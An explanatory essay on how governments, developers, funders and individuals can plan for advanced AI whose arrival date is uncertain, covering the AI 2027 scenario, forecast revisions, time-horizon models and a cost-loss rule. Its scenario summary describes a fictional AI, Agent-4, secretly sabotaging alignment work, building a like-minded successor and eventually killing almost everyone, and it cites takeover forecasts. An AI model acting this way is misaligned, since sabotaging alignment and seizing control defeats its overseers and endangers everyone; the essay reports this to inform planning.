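# Planning for advanced AI when its arrival date is uncertain: how to act on a possible 2027 without over-committing

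## What it means to plan for a possible 2027 arrival

AI capable of transforming the world might come in 2027, in the 2030s, or not for several decades, and people who study the question full time disagree about which. Anyone whose work or money depends on the answer has to act before knowing it. In this field, a *timeline* is a person's probability distribution over when AI will reach a stated milestone, that is, how likely they think it is by 2027, by 2030, and so on. *Arrival* is the date on which AI reaches the milestone that a plan is about.

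The year 2027 owes much of its fame to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario from the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress. It describes how AI might get from the clumsy assistants of spring 2025 to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, by the end of 2027. The AI company Anthropic had also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines that prediction and rates it as unlikely to come true.

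### The scenario and its date

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that represents the leading American AI firm. Through 2025, its AI agents struggle with everyday errands, while more specialised ones begin to change programming. OpenBrain focuses on building models that are good at AI research, and by early 2026 they help the company make algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would without them. China's government starts to bring the country's AI researchers and chips into one national effort.

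In January 2027, a model named Agent-2 triples the speed of algorithmic research, and OpenBrain uses it only in-house. In February, Chinese spies steal its weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. By March, its successor, Agent-3, can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can, faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, but algorithmic progress speeds up only fourfold because other parts of research become bottlenecks and extra coding labour brings diminishing returns. The speedup reaches tenfold by June and about fiftyfold by September, when Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human.

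Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning its goals are not the ones its makers tried to give it. Staff notice that its alignment work improves when they add random noise to the model, which suggests it had been secretly sabotaging that work. The evidence is circumstantial, and the leading Chinese company is two months behind. A whistleblower leaks a memo, a joint committee of company and government people takes over, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the race continues, Agent-4 builds a successor that shares its goals, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down, moves to a safer kind of system and turns out to have got alignment right. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), co-author Eli Lifland recalled that the team also tried to write a good ending for a world where a few months' delay would not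 be enough, but had trouble making one realistic.

The case for 2027 rests on an extrapolation and a feedback loop. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had been tracking the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled human needs for them. That length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. If the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a person years. A company with automated programmers could use them to build better AI, which would then do more of the research. AI 2027 estimates that this loop could plausibly lead from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year, though it could go up to five times slower or faster.

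The team also kept 2027 for a practical reason. When they began writing, it was Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he saw an even chance of AI at the level of top human experts. By publication his median had slipped to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Lifland told AXRP that moving the whole plot back a year or two would have been a lot of work. Everyone also still considered 2027 close to the single most likely year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate that events had moved at about three quarters of the story's pace by July 2026.

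Much of the press nonetheless took the title as a confident prediction. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, lists articles in the *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* that did so. Some of them also compared the old most likely year with a new median and reported the difference as a change of mind, though part of that gap had existed from the start.

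### Forecasts, scenarios, plans and commitments

Some of that confusion comes from mixing up forecasts and scenarios. A forecast puts a probability on a stated event by a stated date. A scenario follows a single path in detail, and every detail makes the whole path less likely. Lifland gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AIs end up with in *AI 2027*, and any other specific guess would also have been unlikely. Choosing the most probable outcome at each step doesn't solve this problem. Suppose, to adapt an example of Lifland's, that some drastic event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A story built from the most probable outcome each month would always leave the event out, even though it is slightly more likely than not to happen within two years.

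A plan sets out what somebody will do, in what order and under what conditions. It can be a good plan even if the scenario that prompted it never happens, just as a fire drill is worth holding in a building that never burns. *AI 2027* is a scenario rather than a plan. It recommends neither of its endings, and its authors saved their proposals for a later publication, *AI 2040: Plan A*. A commitment goes further than a plan because it is a promise that other people can hold the planner to, even when keeping it becomes inconvenient. The main kind in AI is the if-then commitment, in which a developer promises certain safeguards once a model has a certain ability.

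Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast dates on the assumption that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, without any government stepping in to slow it. That is a sensible assumption for a forecast, but a government deciding whether to step in can't treat the dates as fixed, because its own decision could change them.

### Arrival of what?

"AI arrives in 2027" has no definite meaning until someone names the milestone. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) provides two of the definitions below, Automated Coder and top-expert AI. The superhuman AI researcher appears in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), and superintelligence is used as in *AI 2027*. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord prefers to plan around transformative AI, because events after that point would disrupt most plans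 still under way.

| Milestone | AI has reached it when | A decision that turns on it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | how closely a developer guards and monitors the models it uses in-house |
| Superhuman AI researcher | a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | whether to pause, and how soon an international agreement has to be ready |
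| Top-expert AI | it is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | unemployment insurance, retraining, the choice of a profession |
| Superintelligence | it is much better than the best human at every cognitive task | whether anyone may build such a system, and under whose control |
| Transformative AI | it changes civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress | books, new research fields and other work that needs years to pay off |

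In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives nine months after the superhuman coder, a slightly stronger system than the Automated Coder. Lifland argues for a short gap because he expects the time until coding is automated to correlate with the time from then to superintelligence. Early automation of coding would suggest that AI progress needs less computing power and fewer new ideas than people feared, so the remaining steps should also need less of both.

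Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that this is the link that people with later dates dispute. An AI that excels at AI research may still need data from medicine, law or manufacturing before it matches the experts there, and collecting that data could be slow. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, treats the further step from very capable AI to a changed world as a separate claim, and notes that electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. Even within the AI Futures Project, the time from Automated Coder to top-expert AI is uncertain. For the August update, Brendan Halstead ran simulations that limited this time to two, five or ten years, or set no limit, with equal weight on each option.

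Tadepalli's objection seems right, and planners should keep separate dates for separate milestones. But it offers little reassurance to anyone whose decisions depend on the early milestones. If a model that can do AI research arrives in 2027, its developer will have to protect it from theft whether or not it can also run a hospital.

### How much time is left

As of December 2026, AI is well on the way to the earliest of these milestones. Frontier models can finish many software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR's figure was about 14 hours when AXRP recorded its interview, and the test was running short of tasks hard enough to be informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. It attributed roughly 80% of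 the current speed-up to AI itself, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Most of this evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is much more relevant to coding and AI research than to the later milestones.

*AI 2027* places automated coding in March 2027. That date was almost two years away when the story was published and is now about three months away. A milestone in the middle of 2027 would be about seven months away, and one at the very end of the year just under thirteen.

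Whether that is enough depends on *lead time*, the time between deciding on a measure and having it work. Ord puts the lead time of a book at about five years, including the publisher's delays and the year or more before a book has much influence. A doctorate also takes years, and a new field takes longer. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe, about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord did not know what the phrase meant. Hundreds of people now work in it. A book, doctorate or field begun today would not help with a 2027 arrival, but it could help with one in 2035.

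The other property that matters is *reversibility*, meaning how much of a decision one can undo and how hard that would be. Someone who moves to a new city and rents out the old house can move back. Someone who sold it may find that it now costs twice as much, or that the new owners won't sell. In AI, the clearest case of an irreversible decision is publishing a model's weights, since the developer can never collect all the copies. Holding a model back seems much easier to undo, because the company can release it the next month, but it may lose ground to competitors that it can't regain. When OpenBrain debates a pause in the AI 2027 scenario, it leads its Chinese rival by two months.

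### Four planners

An AI developer decides what to train, what to use in-house, what to release and how much to spend on security and safety. Decisions about training and in-house use can matter more than release, since OpenBrain gets into most of its trouble with models that the public has never seen. Developers also have to act on unclear evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, yet thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

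Governments can pass laws, require outside testing, restrict chip exports, negotiate with rivals and prepare for unemployment. Nearly all of this is slow. In *AI 2027*, American officials begin a contingency plan in August 2027 for an AI escaping human control, four months before superintelligence. Government measures can also be hard to reverse. Ord's example is the American export controls on chips, which make sense if AI arrives soon. If it arrives in 2035, they may have given China thirteen years and a strong motive to build its own chip industry, and lifting the controls then would not make that industry go away.

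A funder has to choose between work that can produce results in months, such as adding staff to an existing research team, and work whose value builds slowly. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, is an example of the slower kind. Ord and Will MacAskill founded it in 2009, and it has more than 10,000 members today. A funder who judged it on its first year or two would probably have missed most of its value. If the outlook changes, a funder can let a two-year grant lapse more easily than it can take back an endowment.

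For an individual, the choices are about training, jobs and savings. Ord hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AI might come too soon for the book to matter, but he turned out to have enough time. Kokotajlo wrote in February 2024 that he expected to need money within three years, because he saw about a 50% chance of human-level AI by around then. By January 2026, his median estimate was the end of 2030. A savings plan based only on his median would have needed revising in less than two years.

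### Two errors

All four planners can go wrong by treating 2027 as settled. Someone who does this drops every project that needs more than a year, uses up their reserves and perhaps tells everyone else to do the same. If advanced AI still hasn't arrived in 2028, they have no reserves left and people no longer listen to them. Ord expects a backlash of this kind during 2027, because so many people heard of the scenario as a firm prediction. The mistake is tempting in late 2026, when a hurried reader can easily miss the "might" or "may" in warnings about AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports a warning from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that AIs might take over within six to twelve months. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, tells the military readers of *Defense One* that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year.

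The opposite error is to use uncertainty as a reason to do nothing. Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and who carries on as before because the experts also find it credible that it won't. A minister makes the same mistake by hearing that experts allow for both early and late dates and settling on the late one because it suits the budget. Others say they are waiting for better evidence, but Ord answers that the uncertainty will probably not be resolved until the events are about to happen, when only the crudest responses are left.

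The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how quickly expected arrival dates can change. In November 2025 Kokotajlo was telling people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Twelve months later Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. Anyone who had postponed a measure that takes a year to put in place because of the later date had by then lost a year in which they could have completed it.

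## Turning forecasts into a probability distribution

A planner who has to act while experts disagree about when advanced AI will arrive needs one set of probabilities over arrival dates to base decisions on, called a *planning distribution*. To build one, the planner names the milestone, collects forecasts of only that milestone, checks what each forecaster assumed, combines the forecasts, and writes down the result along with the evidence that would change it. The mathematics is easy, and most errors come from skipping a step.

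Planners often don't specify which event they are forecasting, because people use "timeline" to mean different things. It can mean the time until somebody builds a system with a given ability, AI changes the physical world, humans drop out of AI research, human decisions stop mattering, an AI takeover becomes visible, or everyone is dead. Mowshowitz sees good reasons to care about all six, but they could be years apart. A developer needs its security in place before the first of these dates, while a treaty might still help at any time before human decisions stop mattering.

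### Three numbers from one curve

Toby Ord's essay for Forethought reproduces Kokotajlo's distribution for top-expert AI as it stood in early 2026. The curve peaks in 2028, the single most likely year (the *mode*), but Kokotajlo saw only a 27% chance that top-expert AI would arrive by then. The *median*, or even-odds date, was 2030. The *80% interval* ran from 2027 to some point after 2050, with a 10% chance of arrival before it and a 10% chance after it. The curve is lopsided because arrival can't happen in the past but could take decades, so the mode comes before the median.

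Ord imagines Kokotajlo explaining this to a smart policymaker, who concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, that it could be next year or six presidential terms from now, and that there is a one in five chance it falls outside even that range. Ord considers this a much better summary than "four years", which almost everyone would hear as three to five. The curve gives a 28% chance to the current American presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to later terms. A planner who prepared only for the next term, because it is the most likely, would have about a two in three chance of being wrong.

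Ord's own distribution is for transformative AI, which by his definition could also take over the world if misaligned. The median is 2038, and the 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. He thinks there is about a one in five chance that it arrives in the next five years. In July 2026 he told Wiblin (2026) that his median was still 2038 and he couldn't rule out its arrival in nine months.

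Two people who share a distribution like this can still sound as if they disagree. If Ord's numbers are right, one person can correctly warn that AI might transform the world within a few years, and another can correctly answer that ten or twenty years is more likely than two or three.

### How one team's dates moved

The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts in public, so a planner can see how far a careful forecast moves in a year and a half. At the start of that period, Scott Alexander, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that it be read as an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning there was about a four in five chance that progress would be slower. The table gives the later medians.

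| Forecast made | Kokotajlo, top-expert AI | Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | Lifland, Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | | |
| Start of 2026 | end of 2030 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |

The April 2026 revision was based mostly on evidence about coding. New models had kept to the faster trend in METR's measurements of task length, or *time horizon*, so the AI Futures Project shortened its estimate of the doubling time. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. If time horizons doubled steadily every four months, this change alone would bring the forecast date forward by about six months.

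In August the forecast dates hardly changed, and Kokotajlo put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast for this milestone to 2027 and put the chance of top-expert AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Their biggest reason was METR's measurement of faster progress at Anthropic, from which they infer that AI is now progressing 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

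A result that a model rated so unlikely is a reason to doubt the model as well as the date. The team looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion, and meanwhile tried several quick extrapolations. In one, Kokotajlo and his colleagues kept only the simulated futures from their old model that matched METR's estimate, and got a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. Extending the trend in staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028, and most of the other methods gave dates in the second half of 2027. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since most of the methods start from data about one company. Tadepalli also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably drove some of Anthropic's acceleration.

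### The flaw in the original model

In mid-2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the code behind *AI 2027*'s dates and found a more basic problem. One of the forecast's two methods started from the length of task that AI could then complete 80% of the time, about 15 minutes of human work, and assumed this length would double every four and a half months. The forecasters gave roughly 40% of their probability to a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

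The doublings then take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on. However many there are, they add up to no more than 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years, wherever it starts. On this curve, an AI that could do only a nanosecond of work in 2025 would still become a superhuman coder before the end of the decade. A reader of the forecast tested this by changing the starting time horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035.

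titotal allowed that such a curve could serve as an approximation over a short period, but found little evidence for this one in particular. The forecasters had attached no uncertainty to the 10%, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. They had also argued that companies now release models sooner after training them, and that this supported a steeper curve. In fact it suggests the opposite. If the older models sat finished for months before release, the real gaps between generations were longer than the release dates imply, and progress was slower.

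Lifland agreed to remove that argument, and his revised version put a range around the 10%. The team later built a new model. In its August update, the AI Futures Project listed the disagreement over how sharply the time-horizon curve bends as a "huge" weakness. It also added two methods that depend less on that curve, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on company revenue.

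The criticism of the model's structure was right, but a badly built model can be wrong in either direction. The model's forecast for the superhuman coder was December 2028. Lifland distrusted it and kept his own median at 2030, and in August he still thought 2030 looked closer. By November he expected the superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, to arrive in 2027.

### A model small enough to check by hand

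The method that the team now likes best has a simple version with three inputs. *Coding uplift* is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1x means no help at all, so the model tracks uplift minus one, and assumes that this quantity doubles at a steady rate until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder:

months until arrival = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at the milestone − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)]

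In August, Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a milestone at 20x. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Starting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. Changing one input at a time shows which inputs matter.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift at the milestone | Automated Coder arrives |
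|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | November 2027 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | September 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2029 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | September 2028 |

Raising the milestone from 20x to 32x, the figure in the team's full model, makes the forecast date only four months later. The present uplift matters far more, but nobody knows it well. A METR study found between 1.04x and 1.2x, though METR thought this too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April 2026, reported about 4x. Kokotajlo's 2x is a judgement between the two, and the plausible values on either side of it give arrival dates for the Automated Coder from autumn 2027 to spring 2029.

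The doubling time is no more certain. Anthropic's surveys show uplift rising from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which means that uplift minus one doubled about every two months. Part of that increase came from a single unusually strong model, and correcting for it gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. But the earlier survey covered 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the team compares its median with a different kind of average from the later survey. Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of respect for Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who both thought the true figure was longer.

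A commenter on the update objected more fundamentally that a tool can make programmers many times faster and still be useless without them, whereas an Automated Coder must, by definition, let a company do without them. The model assumes that a tool that speeds programmers up enough can also work without them. It is still useful to planners, who can change any input they disagree with and see the new date. They do need to enter the right quantity, though. The 1.7x that Lifland and colleagues took from METR's report is a speed-up of AI progress as a whole, which they stress is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

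### Checking predictions against events

Another way to test a forecast is to see how its early predictions turned out. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the quantities predicted in *AI 2027* were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the AI Futures Project put the figure at 70–90%, depending on which quantities it counted and how it averaged them.

A pace converts easily into a date. The scenario takes 1.75 years to go from April 2025 to an Automated Coder at about the start of 2027. At 90% of that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in March 2027, at 75% in mid-2027 (after 2.33 years), and at 60% in early 2028. This assumes a constant pace and ignores other ways events differed from the scenario. China's government had not merged its AI companies into one project by August, and the public was paying less attention to AI than the scenario predicted.

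An average of this kind can also hide large differences between measures. Progress can be behind the *AI 2027* schedule on most of them but ahead on how much AI speeds up AI research, which matters most for what comes next. In August, this speed-up was among the quantities furthest behind the scenario. Three months later, Lifland and colleagues put it five months ahead. Much of that reversal came from better measurement, since METR had spent the time between the two estimates inside Anthropic.

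The forecaster Ajeya Cotra ran a smaller test. In January 2026 she named ten tasks in game playing, organising events, video, game design and mathematics. She gave AI an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. In August she scored them in Planned Obsolescence (2026). AI had finished a Pokémon game with little special help and had solved every problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It could probably make a simple visual novel. It had clearly not organised a wedding for 100 guests, and whether it could handle a child's birthday party was uncertain. She decided that AI had, in spirit, written a publishable mathematics paper, one of her 20% tasks, because it could produce the mathematics if not the exposition.

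Cotra estimated, more by impression than by calculation, that the milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities implied that AI would manage about five of the ten tasks by December, and it had managed three or four by mid-August, which is only slightly ahead of an even pace. She also didn't automatically raise her probabilities for the biggest milestones, because she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, and those tend to be the ones AI finds easiest.

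In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared the predictions of several groups with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and Todd had underestimated it too. Mostly only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. Someone who expected what they promised in six months to take six to eighteen would have done well. This is a good reason to give superforecasters less weight than their reputation suggests. But 18 months of rising capabilities can't show who will be right about whether, and how fast, an AI that excels at research would change the world.

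### The range of views in November 2026

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. About three months later, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

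Patel's main reason is mathematics. An OpenAI model had just solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. Ord had pointed out that current systems can prove things but show little sign that they can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI research needs these abilities less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand, so a long list of settled conjectures is of little use to them without new theory. AI companies want a better training recipe and don't much care why it works, so persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields can help them a great deal. This is a good argument that a superhuman AI researcher could arrive early, but a weaker one that AI would soon match the best people in professions where checking an answer takes years.

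In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports Christiano's estimate of a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little below 50%, and worries that some people have begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, is the best-known forecaster on the late side. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought him together with Kokotajlo at the end of November. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, a burst of AI-driven progress, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, and Ord's essay had put his median for automating all remote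 work at 2045. Both agreed that the gap between 20% and 50% was not huge and that either probability was high enough to require a serious plan. A government that has not prepared for a 20% chance does not yet need a more exact estimate.

### How far to defer

Ord responds to this spread by recommending *broad timelines*, a distribution wide enough to include most of what informed people believe. One reason is that too many intelligent and well-informed people disagree for anyone to be confident of a narrow range of years. They come from different fields and bring different evidence. Someone who trusts only their own view has to assume that they have better judgment than their equals, who must be right about half the time in a disagreement. The other reason is that the experts' own distributions are wide. Ord looks at 2023 forecasts from Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil for AI that can do 99% of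 remote jobs, and finds a lot of overlap despite very different medians. He suggests that mixing the three together would be a reasonable choice for a planner.

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research analysis of Anthropic's prediction, accepted the essay's main thesis but thought that most people should still focus on early arrival, partly because effort does more good there. He also considers early arrival fairly likely, with about a 25% chance of fully automated AI research and development within two and a half years and 50% within five. Taking other experts' views into account changes his forecast only a little. It makes his distribution somewhat wider and its median later, but it also raises his probability of very early arrival, so deferring to others needn't make a planner much less worried about the next two years. Greenblatt also tries to publish numbers close to what he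 would believe without deferring, because otherwise forecasters who copy one another would mistake the copying for independent agreement.

Their numbers are also for different milestones, since Ord is forecasting when AI will have changed the world and Greenblatt when it will have automated a laboratory. Ord suggested to Wiblin that the two might be far apart because a new superintelligence would be like a brilliant graduate, who would still have to learn how a particular newspaper or company works. He guesses that this could add six months to twenty years, depending on the job.

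How much to defer to other people's forecasts depends on how well one can judge the arguments. Greenblatt studies AI progress for a living and can judge them directly. Most ministers and funders can't, so Ord's advice suits them better. They should still watch for the echo that Greenblatt describes. METR's report influenced the AI Futures Project and also features in Patel's essay, which Patel worked on with Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*. Treating all of these as separate confirmation would count one report several times.

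AI systems could soon help with the collecting. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers don't yet know how well they do on conditional questions, which are about what will happen if something else happens first. "When will top-expert AI arrive if nobody slows it down?" is a conditional question, so for now a planner can use AI systems for the smaller questions that help estimate the date.

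### A distribution to plan with

Before combining forecasts, a planner should check what conditions they assume. Christiano's estimate and those of the AI Futures Project assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Suppose a planner accepts a 50% chance of some milestone by the end of 2027 on that assumption, but sees a 20% chance of a slowdown that would delay it to 2028 or later. The overall chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2027 is then 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. It may be lower still, because a slowdown is most likely if AI is advancing quickly and frightening people. Someone who might cause the slowdown, such as a government, should plan with the 50%.

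The simplest way to combine forecasts is to average the probabilities they give for the same event by the same date. Erdil's 20% and a figure of 50% for Kokotajlo average to 35% for an intelligence explosion before 2029. Giving Erdil's forecast twice the weight lowers the average to 30%, and giving Kokotajlo's twice the weight raises it to 40%. Averaging their medians would be a mistake, because it produces a single year and discards the early and late possibilities that a plan has to cover.

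The examples in later sections use the following planning distribution, which is illustrative and not an estimate. It is for the arrival of top-expert AI, assuming nobody deliberately slows development.

| Top-expert AI arrives | Probability |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 20% |
| 2028–2030 | 30% |
| After 2030, or never | 50% |

A planner could reach the first number, 20%, by giving one third of the weight to the AI Futures Project, using 50% as the middle of its range, and two thirds to forecasters who put the chance at around 5%. On these figures, 2027 is the most likely single year, since the next three years have a combined probability of 30%. There is still an 80% chance that 2027 will end without top-expert AI.

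The median is the end of 2030, but planning only for that date would cause problems if advanced AI arrived earlier or later. A government that timed its safeguards for 2030 would have little ready in the 20% case. A research group that spent all its money by 2030 would have none left in the half of scenarios where advanced AI arrives later, including all those in which its work would still have years to make a difference.

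Mixing milestones is harder to notice. A labour ministry might read that AI will probably surpass human AI researchers in 2027 and expect mass unemployment the same year. A security team might make the opposite mistake and relax because Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, although models worth stealing could come much earlier.

A minister with a tight budget may be tempted to quote Erdil's 2040, and a campaigner the upper end of the AI Futures Project's range, because each can choose the forecast that suits them. Planners can guard against this by fixing the weight they give each forecast before looking at what the weights imply for the budget, and by writing down their reasons.

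The same note should list what would change the numbers. The 20% should rise if a second company gave outsiders access and they found an acceleration like Anthropic's, and fall if Anthropic's acceleration turned out to come mostly from extra computing power. Evidence that automated researchers trained on code and mathematics were struggling to learn medicine or law would move probability from the first two rows of the table to the third, even if the date for an Automated Coder stayed the same.

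## Comparing the costs of acting too early and too late

Planners need to know how likely advanced AI is to arrive in 2027, and also how much they would lose by preparing for an arrival that doesn't happen or by failing to prepare for one that does. The same probability can justify different decisions when the potential losses differ. A 20% chance of rain is too small to cancel a picnic, but a 20% chance of brake failure is reason enough not to drive.

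### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an *evidence dilemma* for governments. AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act on weak evidence may adopt ineffective or harmful rules and then find them hard to remove, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

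Evidence about AI systems arrives slowly. A model's test scores before release poorly predict what it will do in use, and models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. Developers know far more about their systems than outsiders do, and they keep much of that knowledge private for commercial reasons. Major laws also usually take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Ten months later, models often finish tasks that take a person a day or more. Although "often" is a lower standard than "reliably", a law based on the February figure would already be out of date.

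More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. It makes no policy recommendations, so governments still have to weigh the risk of acting too early against the risk of acting too late themselves.

### What each mistake costs

The American swine flu vaccination programme of 1976 is a clear case of acting too early. Early that year, doctors found a new swine flu among soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. The government feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic and set out to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme that December. The epidemic never came, and the vaccine appeared to have caused several hundred cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse people. Besides the money spent, the programme damaged health officials'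 credibility, and the head of the national disease control agency lost his job.

The government could have made the vaccine and stored it until the virus spread. Officials decided against this because they feared the flu would spread faster than they could vaccinate people. Their worry was reasonable, but it led them to treat making the vaccine and injecting it as one decision, even though only the injections could harm anyone.

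Early AI rules can stay in force after the facts that justified them have changed. Some apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. This was a sensible way to pick out the most capable models when most improvement came from larger training runs. Developers now also make large gains by letting a finished model use more computing power on each question, which a training threshold doesn't count. Bengio and colleagues warn that this may make such thresholds less effective. A government that has put one into law must then amend it or accept that it misses some of the models it was meant to cover.

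Early caution can also delay benefits. When a developer holds a model back for more testing, the public waits longer for any good the model would do in medicine, research or education.

The worst cost of acting too late is harm that nobody can undo. People already use AI to make sexual images of others without their consent. Safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models, whose weights are public, and a better safeguard invented a year after release won't change the copies already in circulation.

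Late action also tends to be hurried and blunt. The first Covid tests the American government sent out in February 2020 were faulty, and for several weeks the country could test very few people. By late March, many states had closed schools and restaurants and told healthy people to stay at home, partly because nobody knew who was infected. More tests in February would have given officials more precise choices in March, though they would not have stopped the pandemic.

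### A rule for a single measure

Decision theory has a simple way to compare these costs, known as the *cost-loss rule*. Meteorologists use it to work out when a weather warning is worth acting on. It needs four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that early action will turn out to be needed
- *L*, the loss if it is needed and nobody has acted
- *r*, the share of that loss that the measure would prevent
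- *C*, the cost of the measure, which the planner pays either way

Without the measure, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the planner pays C and still expects to lose p × (1 − r) × L. Acting is better when C + p × (1 − r) × L is smaller than p × L, which simplifies to:

**act if p × r × L > C**

Suppose a fruit grower could lose a crop worth $100,000 to frost. Heaters would save 80% of it, or $80,000, and cost $4,000 to run for the night. The heaters are worth lighting if the chance of frost is above 4,000 ÷ 80,000, or 5%. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 30%, the grower doesn't need to find out who is right, because both forecasts are above 5%.

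The same is true of many disagreements about AI timelines, but planners have to set p in the rule to the chance that early action is needed, not the chance that AI arrives early. If top-expert AI has a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and half of those arrivals would go well without the measure, p is 10%.

Lead time affects r. A security upgrade that takes 18 months would prevent almost none of the harm from a theft in mid-2027, however good it was when finished. It could fail the test for 2027 but easily pass it for 2029. A bad rule can make r negative, for example by pushing work towards less careful developers.

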